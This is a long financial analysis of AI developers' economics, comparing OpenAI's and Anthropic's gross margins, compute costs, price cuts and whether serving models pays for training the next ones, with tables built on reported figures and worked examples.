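If OpenAI earned its 70% compute margin on Sol before the August price cut, the standard task would have cost it about 20 cents to run and brought in 66 cents, for a gross profit of 46 cents. At the August price of 48 cents, gross profit would fall to 28 cents, so OpenAI would need to sell 1.6 times as many tasks to earn the same total. At GPT-6 Sol's price of 24 cents, it would need to sell about 11 times as many if its costs stayed the same, but only 3.3 times as many if its costs halved.

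(The calculation compares profit before and after the cut. If a rival was about to take OpenAI's customers anyway, keeping the old price would also have reduced its profit, and a smaller increase in sales could justify the cut.)

It also matters whether the developer has idle capacity. The table uses the same $24-an-hour server and assumes that cutting the price from $4.00 to $2.50 per million tokens doubles the number of tokens sold. In the first case, the server starts at 25% utilisation and can handle the extra demand. In the second, it starts at 50%, the most it can average while leaving room for busy hours, so the developer has to rent another server.

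| | Tokens sold per hour | Revenue | Hardware cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity, before the cut | 9 million | $36 | $24 | $12 | 33% |
| Idle capacity, after the cut | 18 million | $45 | $24 | $21 | 47% |
| No spare capacity, before the cut | 18 million | $72 | $24 | $48 | 67% |
| No spare capacity, after the cut | 36 million | $90 | $48 | $42 | 47% |

The same cut nearly doubles gross profit in the first case and reduces it in the second, even though sales double in both. If the second company had to rent the extra server at short notice for $36 an hour, its gross profit would fall further, to $30.

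OpenAI's third-quarter results are consistent with a successful price cut but don't prove one. Revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter, but Dina also credits new models and a bigger push into agents. Most of the cuts came late in the quarter, and the GPT-6 prices took effect only eight days before it ended. The adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That means total costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, but it doesn't show whether gross profit went up or down.

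Investors expect further price cuts across the industry. Peterson's note on Anthropic describes a scenario in which the average price per million tokens falls from $1.75 to $1.00 but yearly revenue rises from $45 billion to more than $200 billion. To produce that revenue at the lower price, customers would have to buy nearly eight times as many tokens. Computing capacity grows 3.5-fold in the scenario, so each watt of electricity would also have to produce about 2.2 times as many tokens.

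## Does serving a model pay for developing the next one?

Serving models has not so far paid for developing the next ones at OpenAI. Its gross profit in 2025 was less than a third of its research and development spending, and its February 2026 forecasts showed that training alone would cost more than the company's revenue in both 2026 and 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that such comparisons are misleading because a year's revenue comes from models already built, while that year's training bill is for a larger model that hasn't earned anything yet. His arithmetic is sound, but whether the argument applies to OpenAI depends on how long each model sells and which costs count as developing it.

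### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Amodei made the argument in an August 2025 interview with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. In his example, a developer trains one model a year. Each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and earns twice its training cost the following year.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
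|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, but the 2023 model made $100 million and the 2024 model made $1 billion. Amodei compares this to founding a new, much more expensive company each year while collecting the income from the previous one.

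The example leaves out the cost of inference, as Amodei acknowledged. With that cost included, each model would only break even at a gross margin of 50%. At OpenAI's 33%, the model that cost $1 billion would bring in $660 million of gross profit and lose $340 million.

In February 2026 Amodei gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel a version of this example that includes inference costs. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion on its successor. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," Amodei said. These numbers are also invented, and Amodei declined to give Anthropic's own.

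Both examples follow the same rule. Let k be a model's gross profit divided by its training cost, and g the growth in training cost from one model to the next. Then:

profit on a model = its training cost × (k − 1)

company's result while selling it = its training cost × (k − g)

A model pays for itself if k is above 1, but the company makes money only if k is above g. In the February example, k is 3 and g is 10, so the company loses $7 billion in a year even though its current model pays for itself. If training costs stopped growing, g would be 1, and any developer whose models pay for themselves would be profitable.

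However, the newest model is always by far the largest investment. If the $10 billion model in the table earned nothing, the loss would be about nine times the combined profit of the two earlier models. A record of profitable models is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be profitable. Amodei accepts that progress could stall, in which case he expects the developer to take a one-time loss and return to its earlier scale.

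Patel objected that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for a couple of months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. If that is right, much of the training bill is a cost of keeping existing customers rather than an optional investment in growth. Amodei replied that training costs only need to level off, and that they eventually must, because computing capacity is growing about threefold a year and he doesn't expect the economy to grow by more than 10 to 20% a year even with advanced AI. This is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show when costs will reach it, and somebody has to finance every larger model until then.

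Amodei also described what the business might look like once growth slows. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it on training. The other half supports $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If inference is a developer's only direct cost, its gross profit exceeds its training bill exactly when training's share of computing costs is lower than its gross margin. In this example, the share is 50% and the margin is 67%.

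OpenAI's February forecasts fail that test for 2026. The company planned to spend $32 billion on training and about $14 billion on inference, so training was 69% of the total, compared with a gross margin of about 52%. Through 2030, training makes up 66% of planned computing costs, about equal to the highest gross margin OpenAI expects.

Demand also affects the result, because developers commit to computing capacity a year or two before they use it. If customers want more than expected, Amodei said, the developer moves chips from training to inference and makes more money. If demand in the $100 billion example used $70 billion of computing instead of $50 billion, revenue would be $210 billion and profit $110 billion, with only $30 billion left for training. If demand used only $30 billion, the company would lose $10 billion. Extra demand raises profit only when the extra users pay, however,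 and in 2025 OpenAI had more demand than it had planned for and earned almost nothing from the excess.

Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in August 2025: "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." This claim is weaker than Amodei's, since a company can make money on inference without ever earning back what its models cost to develop. Altman expects inference revenue to outgrow training costs eventually. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* reports a podcast interview in which he said concern would be reasonable if OpenAI had a lot of computing capacity that it couldn't use profitably. That is a sensible warning sign of overbuilding, but a developer could use every chip it has and still never recover its training costs.

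### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

Epoch AI tested the argument on GPT-5 in a January 2026 study, revised in March. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so the study covers everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. Monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion in December, which implies about $6 billion for the period.

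| GPT-5's four months as flagship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users, and related technology | −$4.3 billion |
| Pay for staff who run and sell the models | −$1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | −$0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −$0.2 billion |
| Result before development costs | −$0.1 billion |

Gross profit was therefore a little under $2 billion, and the other operating costs used up all of it. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different assumptions and got a gross margin between 25% and 45% in 90% of the runs. The margin after the other operating costs ranged from −30% to 10%. Microsoft's share of revenue, which the study leaves out, would have added up to $1.2 billion in costs.

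Some of these estimates are rough. OpenAI gave its employees about $6 billion in shares in 2025. Epoch AI assigned 40% of staff pay to running the models because about 40% of OpenAI's computing went to inference. It also assumed that marketing spending had grown in line with revenue since 2024, and was least sure of this figure. Neither assumption affects the gross profit.

Development cost is harder to define. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on pay and $1 billion on data. It then counted only the spending between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, on 16 April and that of GPT-5. Spending was rising quickly, so this period accounted for about 35% of the year's total, or $5.3 billion.

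By this estimate, GPT-5 earned back about a third of its development cost before OpenAI replaced it. The audited accounts, which came out after the study, put research and development spending for 2025 at $19.2 billion, 28% above Epoch AI's estimate. If GPT-5 accounted for the same 35% share of that spending, it would have cost $6.7 billion to develop and recovered only about 27% of that.

Epoch AI warns that there is no clear-cut way to divide research costs among models. Work on earlier reasoning models probably helped GPT-5, which would raise its true cost, but some of the work on GPT-5 will also help its successors, which would lower that cost. The study also counts all of OpenAI's research spending in those months as a cost of GPT-5, including spending on unrelated products.

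These objections matter less for a series of models than for a single one. If each flagship is charged for the research done since the previous flagship came out, every month of research counts exactly once, and an error in GPT-5's favor would be an error against some other model. The test then compares OpenAI's gross profit with its research spending a few months earlier, and the gap between them in 2025 was too large for the choice of dates to explain.

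### How long a model has to sell

GPT-5 failed to recover its development cost mainly because it had so little time. OpenAI's revenue during the period averaged about $1.5 billion a month. The table shows how long the company would have needed to recover the cost at that rate.

| Gross margin | Gross profit per month | Time to recover $5.3 billion | Time to recover $6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
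| 30% | $0.45 billion | 12 months | 15 months |
| 50% | $0.75 billion | 7 months | 9 months |
| 70% | $1.05 billion | 5 months | 6 months |

GPT-5 had four months to cover development costs, so even a margin typical of successful software companies would not have been enough. Growing revenue shortens the time a model needs to cover those costs, but a rival's new model can overtake it at any time. Epoch AI notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

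Epoch AI also did the calculation with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 counted as one product, since GPT-5.2 could be seen as a continuation of GPT-5. In its first three months, GPT-5.2 added about $2 billion of gross profit, which brought the family's total to about $4 billion. But GPT-5.2 probably needed at least two more months of research, which raised the development cost to more than $7 billion. Epoch AI thought the family might break even after another three months. By July 2026, however, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 followed in September.

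Customers mostly stay when one model replaces another, so a model's short life is much less damaging than it would be if the company had to win them back each time. But the company has to keep paying for new models to hold on to the same customers.

Epoch AI, which discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and help a company raise funds for a successor that earns far more. The study cites Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. But Uber didn't have to replace its main product every few months, so the comparison supports patience with losses more than it supports Amodei's argument.

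### Gross profit against the training budget

The table makes the same comparison for the whole company, using the February 2026 forecasts reported by The Decoder. It applies both ends of OpenAI's forecast gross margin range.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue | $30 billion | $62 billion |
| Gross profit at a 52% margin | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| Gross profit at a 67% margin | $20 billion | $42 billion |
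| Training budget | $32 billion | About $65 billion |
| Shortfall at 52% | $16 billion | $33 billion |
| Shortfall at 67% | $12 billion | $23 billion |
| Shortfall if inference were free | $2 billion | $3 billion |

Raising the margin from 52% to 67% would close a little over a quarter of the gap in either year, and even a margin of 100% would not close it completely. The gap excludes marketing, administration and most researchers' pay, which is one reason the forecast cash burn is even larger.

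Amodei would compare each year's training costs with the next year's gross profit, which makes the forecasts look much better. Gross profit of $32 billion to $42 billion in 2027 would at least cover the $32 billion cost of computing for training in 2026. To cover the $65 billion cost for 2027, OpenAI would need revenue of $97 billion to $125 billion in 2028.

That version depends on counting only computing as the cost of a model. The result is less favorable if the cost includes researchers' pay and everything else OpenAI classes as research and development in its audited accounts. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.6 billion, or 71% of the $7.8 billion it spent on research and development in 2024. If it reaches the $35 billion of revenue it now expects in 2026 and keeps its first-quarter margin of 39%, its gross profit will be about $13.7 billion, again 71% of the previous year's research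 and development spending. The margin would have to be about 55% to cover all of that spending.

Revenue growth could close the gap much faster than a better margin could. At the $105 billion of revenue OpenAI now expects for 2027, a gross margin of 62% would cover the whole February training budget. But OpenAI's planned payments for 2027 have risen by about $26 billion since February, and some of that increase is probably for training. Lowering training costs matters more than lowering inference costs, though TechSpot writes that OpenAI's hope of becoming profitable by 2030 depends partly on both.

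### The losses in 2025 and early 2026

The accounts published by Zitron and the first-quarter figures reported by 龙 show how much of OpenAI's loss comes from research and development. The last row shows what the operating loss would have been without that spending.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
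| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Sales, marketing and administration | $2.0 billion | $7.3 billion | About $2.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Loss without research and development | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

Research and development accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss in each period. But OpenAI would still have lost money without it, which contradicts Altman's claim that only training kept the company from being very profitable. Training is only part of research and development. According to the accounts, $10.6 billion of the 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks most of that was for training. Without that payment, OpenAI would still have lost $10.3 billion.

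Altman may have been leaving out pay in shares. If 40% of the $6 billion in shares went to staff outside research, as Epoch AI assumes, excluding their share pay as well as all research and development would turn the $1.7 billion loss into a profit of about $0.7 billion. That profit would be only 5% of revenue, and reaching it requires excluding far more than training costs.

OpenAI also gives investors a profit figure that excludes research computing costs. Digital Today, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company was on track for a small operating profit by that measure. This claim is more modest than Altman's and probably more accurate.

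A better gross margin would have removed only a small part of the 2025 loss. Meeting the 46% target would have cut the loss by $1.7 billion, or 8%. Raising the margin in the accounts from 43% to 70% would have cut it by $3.6 billion, or 17%. Even with no cost of revenue, OpenAI would have lost $13.4 billion.

### Why the margin improved while the loss grew

OpenAI's losses continued to grow in 2026. The adjusted figures below exclude stock-based compensation and come from The Decoder for the first quarter and Dina for the second and third. CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) gives the second-quarter loss including stock-based compensation, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) gives the amount of that compensation for the third quarter. The other figures are calculated from these.

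| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −122% | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating loss | $7.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Costs before share pay | $12.7 billion | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share pay | $2.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Operating loss with share pay | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $13.5 billion |

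Including stock-based pay, OpenAI lost about $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $20.9 billion in all of 2025. Relative to revenue, the loss hardly changed, going from 160% to 157%.

The adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The margin improved because revenue grew by 49% while costs grew by only 24%. But costs were two and a half times revenue in the second quarter, so the rise in costs added more dollars than the rise in revenue, and the total loss grew.

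A company whose costs are 2.5 times its revenue can reduce its loss only if revenue grows more than 2.5 times as fast as costs in percentage terms. To keep its third-quarter loss at $10.1 billion, OpenAI would have needed revenue to grow 61%, to about $10.8 billion.

The operating margin could have improved even if models became no cheaper to serve. Suppose the gross margin was 39% in both quarters. Gross profit would have risen from $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion, and all other costs from about $12.7 billion to $14.8 billion. Those other costs, mostly research, would have grown by 17%, far less than revenue, and that difference alone would have produced the whole improvement. The main cause was probably sales growth. According to 金融界, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue.

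The ratio of costs to revenue has since become easier to improve. Costs were 2.1 times revenue in the third quarter, and Dina reports that annualized revenue had reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September. Even if sales stayed at that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion. The adjusted loss would then shrink only if costs rose by less than $2.5 billion, but they rose by about $4.1 billion in each of the two previous quarters.

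## Do other developers earn better margins?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns better margins than OpenAI. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing, including the cost of training new models. OpenAI probably spent more on computing than it earned in revenue over the same months. Anthropic's lead is recent, since in 2025 it spent more on computing relative to revenue than OpenAI did. Its margin also slipped in the third quarter of 2026.

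Anthropic published these figures itself, so they are more reliable than the leaked documents behind most of what outsiders know about OpenAI. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The 2026 statements are unaudited.

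### Revenue and computing by quarter

Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts the second-quarter expense at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Most of the other amounts in the table come from Peterson. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, and the first-quarter value is calculated from half-year figures.

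| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion | About −12% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion | 15% |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 57% | −$1.3 billion | About 13% |

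OpenAI's adjusted operating margins for the same three quarters were −122%, −150% and −109%.

Peterson reports that $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the nine months came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing, which used no cash.

The compute line covers more than a cost of revenue would because, as Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO*, it includes training new models as well as serving customers. Peterson warns that it does not establish a gross margin. The equivalent for OpenAI would be its inference and training bills added together. Anthropic had 52% of its second-quarter revenue left after paying for compute. Its gross margin was almost certainly higher, because gross margin excludes training. It could be lower only if payment fees, customer support and other direct costs exceeded all of Anthropic's computing costs for training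 and research.

Two estimates from June therefore look too low. PitchBook (2026) inferred from computing data that Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin was about 44%, before the prospectus was public. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put it at roughly 50%, rising to 77% by 2028, based on projections Anthropic had shared with investors. The same projections put second-quarter revenue at $10.9 billion and operating profit at $559 million. Anthropic beat both, with $11.6 billion and $974 million.

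It had done less well the year before, when, according to Muppidi, it missed its own margin forecasts, as OpenAI did.

The improvement was sudden. According to Lorica, Anthropic brought in about 40 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and less than 70 cents in the last quarter of that year. (Tully gives both 67 cents and a ratio of 0.69.) The figure then rose to about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second. From the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue rose 5.7-fold, from $2.0 billion to $11.6 billion, while computing costs less than doubled.

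Those costs rose only about 13% in the first quarter, while revenue more than doubled. Anthropic may have moved chips from training to serving customers, which Amodei said a developer does when demand exceeds its plans. More efficient models would also have lowered the ratio of costs to revenue. A shift of chips would be less encouraging, because a developer that keeps taking them from training will eventually fall behind.

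### The third quarter

Anthropic's computing costs rose by $4.3 billion in the third quarter and its revenue by $5.4 billion. Rijo reports that the amended prospectus attributes the operating loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

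The adjusted margin excludes those charges, so it better shows the effect of computing costs. It fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the short-term computing, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic did not say how much more it paid. The table shows how the quarter would have looked if the same capacity had been available at long-term prices.

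| Assumed extra price of short-term computing | Same capacity at long-term prices | All computing, share of revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 billion | 58% | 15% |
| 15% | $4.3 billion | 54% | 19% |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | 48% | 25% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 43% | 30% |

A 15% premium would explain the whole fall in the adjusted margin, and a 50% premium would explain the whole rise in computing's share of revenue. Both estimates hold only if Anthropic rented little capacity this way in the second quarter. If it was already renting a lot, short-term prices explain less of the change.

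Anthropic also earned less per token. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without those reductions, and with the same usage, computing would have been 56% of revenue instead of 58%, so lower prices account for about two points of the ten-point rise.

OpenAI also had to buy capacity at short notice in 2025, but much of its extra use brought in no revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than its computing bill, though only about 6 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became adjusted operating profit. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, wonders whether demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, since revenue growth slowed from 144% in the previous quarter to 47%. A shortage of computing capacity could also have slowed growth, and heavy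 buying at high prices fits a shortage better than weak demand.

### What does the 85% margin measure?

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from The Information, highlighted a much higher figure for Anthropic. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 85% is Anthropic's gross margin on inference, which excludes the cost of training. 许's article reports a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts the day after Anthropic filed its prospectus. The article's opening summary attributes the figure to the prospectus, but the body attributes it to SemiAnalysis's own method, so it is safer to treat it as an analyst's estimate than as a margin Anthropic has reported.

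The estimate is plausible. If inference cost 15% of second-quarter revenue, it came to about $1.7 billion. The other $3.8 billion of computing, or 69% of the total, would have gone mostly on training and research. Training also made up 69% of computing costs in OpenAI's February plan for 2026.

The analysts used three other margins, and 许 warns that they are not interchangeable.

| SemiAnalysis measure | Value | Comparison with the prospectus figures |
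|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | 41% | Revenue minus all computing was 45% of revenue in the first half |
| Incremental gross margin | Almost 90% | Cannot be checked without the inference bill |
| Incremental operating margin | 40% | From the first quarter to the second, 39% of added revenue became operating profit |

An incremental margin is the share of each additional dollar of revenue that the company keeps. The 40% figure closely matches the change between the first two quarters, so that is probably what the analysts were describing. One of them, Joey Brookhart, said that almost all the added revenue from customers who pay by usage becomes profit. The third-quarter figures, released a week later, don't support this. Operating profit fell by $1.5 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

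SemiAnalysis's 41% figure for compute margin seems to subtract the cost of all computing, including training, while OpenAI's 70% figure subtracts only the cost of inference for paying users. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that OpenAI is far ahead.

No OpenAI figure matches Anthropic's 85% exactly, but two are roughly comparable. If the 85% covers inference for paying customers only, the best comparison is OpenAI's 70% in October 2025. If it covers everyone who uses Claude, the best comparison is the 36% of revenue OpenAI had left in 2025 after paying $8.4 billion for all its inference. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin of 33% is a slightly worse match because it also subtracts other direct costs. Anthropic is ahead on either comparison, though its figure is more recent and serving costs fall quickly.

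### Total computing at Anthropic and OpenAI

The sum of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft is one estimate of its total computing costs. In the audited accounts for 2025, the payments come to $17.2 billion, or 131% of revenue.

The payments to Microsoft are an imperfect measure of computing costs. They probably include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, between $1.4 billion and $2.6 billion, and subtracting that share would reduce the ratio to between 112% and 121%. They also leave out OpenAI's payments to other cloud companies, and including them would raise the ratio. Separately, adding the $8.4 billion inference bill to Epoch AI's figure of $8.3 billion for research computing gives a ratio of 128%. About 130% is a reasonable estimate for the year.

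No comparable payment figures are available for 2026. In 2025, the payments to Microsoft were about 61% of OpenAI's costs, excluding stock-based compensation. If computing made up the same share of the $50.4 billion OpenAI spent in the first nine months of 2026, it cost about $31 billion, or 138% of revenue.

| Computing as a share of revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | 172% | |
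| All of 2025 | About 161% | About 130% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 57% | About 140% |

The 2026 estimate for OpenAI is rough, but the gap is too large to be caused by the method. To match Anthropic's 57%, OpenAI would have had to spend only about $12.7 billion on computing, a quarter of its total costs. In February it planned to spend about $46 billion on training and inference over the year, which is 132% of the revenue it now expects.

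Anthropic's ratio fell because its revenue in the first nine months grew 13-fold from a year earlier, while its computing costs grew about 4.3-fold. OpenAI's ratio was lower in 2025 and seems to have changed little since.

A lower ratio can also mean that a company is investing less in its next models. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training alone in 2026, while Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on all its computing in nine months, or about $25 billion a year at that pace. Part of the difference between the two companies therefore comes from how much OpenAI has chosen to spend on training rather than the cost of serving customers.

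### Is the difference due to free users?

The Chinese business site 钛媒体 attributes the difference to the two companies' customers. Its article *最贵的AI，最先赚到了钱* describes Anthropic as a company with no free service, advertising or price cuts that serves only businesses able to pay $10 million a year, while OpenAI pays to serve 800 million free users. The contrast is real, but the article greatly exaggerates it. Rijo reports that only about 250 customers spend more than $10 million a year, and Peterson counts about 40 million smaller customers, who bring in 26% of revenue. Anthropic has also cut prices, as the $600 million shows.

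Still, most of Anthropic's revenue rises with use. Customers who pay for what they use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the rest. A business that gives its coding agents twice as much work will typically pay about twice as much, while a ChatGPT subscriber on a flat fee pays the same regardless of use. By the third quarter, customers were spending about $9 for every $1 they had spent a year earlier, a ratio called net revenue retention.

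Free users account for much of the difference in inference margins. Excluding them raises OpenAI's 2025 margin after inference from 36% to about 66%. If Anthropic's 85% margin covers all Claude users, both free and paying, that removes about 30 of the 49 points between the two companies.

Free users explain much less of the gap in total computing spending. If each free ChatGPT user still costs $6.30 a year, free users cost OpenAI about $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 19% of revenue. Without that cost, OpenAI's total computing spending would fall from about 138% of revenue to 119%, still more than twice Anthropic's 57%. Most of the remaining gap must come from OpenAI's heavier spending on training and from differences in how much revenue each company earns on the computing it uses to serve customers.

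SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference capacity rose from about $16 million in 2025 to more than $60 million. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and $20 billion of annualized revenue in 2025. If 40% of that capacity served users, the share Epoch AI assumes for computing costs, OpenAI earned about $26 million per megawatt. This rough comparison also suggests that OpenAI was ahead in 2025 and that Anthropic has since overtaken it.

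Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis partly attributes Anthropic's margins to its use of chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. A company with good enough software can move work to whichever new chip is cheapest. That probably helps, but its effect is hard to separate from those of higher use and higher prices.

### Prices

Anthropic's best models cost more per token than OpenAI's. The table uses the prices that Peterson lists for Anthropic, OpenAI's September prices, and the same office task as before (60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens).

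| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Price of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.20 |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 48 cents |
| Anthropic Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | 24 cents |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 24 cents |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1.2 cents |

Price alone could account for the gap between an 85% and a 70% margin. Suppose a developer charges $100 for work that costs it $15 in inference, a margin of 85%. A rival that does the same work at the same cost but charges $50 has a margin of 70%. Anthropic charges exactly twice as much per token for Opus 5.5 as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Sol, so it could have the higher margin without being more efficient, though the two models may not cost the same to run.

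A margin that depends on price is also easier for a competitor to reduce. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at the personnel software company Rippling, and OpenAI's did 16%. By October the positions had reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which attributes the shift to OpenAI's lower prices. *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post about that report, adds that OpenAI gave discounts to the software company Replit, the training company DataCamp and a US bank.

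Customers also leave for reasons other than price. Peterson cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

These are individual cases, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter when most of OpenAI's price cuts took effect. But Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers who can negotiate prices. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same usage in the third quarter, computing would have cost 116% of revenue instead of 58%. It would have needed far more usage to make up the difference, and would probably have bought much of the extra capacity at short-term prices.

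### Revenue before or after the cloud partners' share

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a cloud company makes the sale, it can keep part of what the customer pays. The developer may then count the full price as revenue and record the cloud company's share as an expense, or count only the amount it receives. Under accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer gets it.

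Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud service, the cloud company keeps $20, and inference costs the developer $15.

| How the developer records the sale | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, with the partner's share under marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Full price, with the partner's share in cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% |
| Only the amount received | $80 | $15 | 81% |

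The developer keeps $65 in each case, but its gross margin can differ by 20 points. According to Sacra, OpenAI counts only what it receives on certain sales through Microsoft. If Anthropic counts the full price, comparing the two companies' revenue or gross margins can be misleading.

But the counting method can't explain the difference in computing costs. If Anthropic counts the full price customers pay through its partners, the partners' share might be 10% of its total revenue, which is a high figure because Anthropic also sells directly. Subtracting that share from revenue would raise computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 from 57% to 63% of revenue. Partners would have to keep about 60% of everything Anthropic's customers pay for the ratio to reach OpenAI's, which is about 140%.

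### Google

Google doesn't publish a separate margin for Gemini, its family of AI models, so Gemini's margin can't be compared with Anthropic's 85% or OpenAI's 33%. Google's main cost advantage is that it trains and runs Gemini in its own data centers on chips it designs, called TPUs. Peterson thinks this can make inference cheaper. A developer that rents chips pays for the cloud company's profit as well as for the hardware and electricity.

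Suppose the cloud company earns a 40% margin on the chips it rents out. A developer that spends $30 on rented inference for every $100 of revenue would spend only $18 if it could get the same chips at cost, and its margin would rise from 70% to 82%. But the owner of the chips has to buy them in advance and loses money when they sit idle.

Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google can also put the model into Search and its office software. If most of those people pay nothing extra, Google, like OpenAI, has to cover the cost of serving them, but it has cheaper computing and an established advertising business to help pay for it. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, so it earns money when customers choose Claude over Gemini.

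Anthropic is moving partway towards Google's model. Tully reports that it has begun buying chips for dedicated data centers that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects this capacity to replace its expensive short-term computing, and the company has signed very large contracts for future years.

The change will also make Anthropic's accounts harder to compare with earlier ones. A company that buys chips pays for them at once but records the expense over several years. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026 and had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Once it starts buying chips on a large scale, its margin could improve while its cash flow gets worse.

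### Companies that host open-weight models

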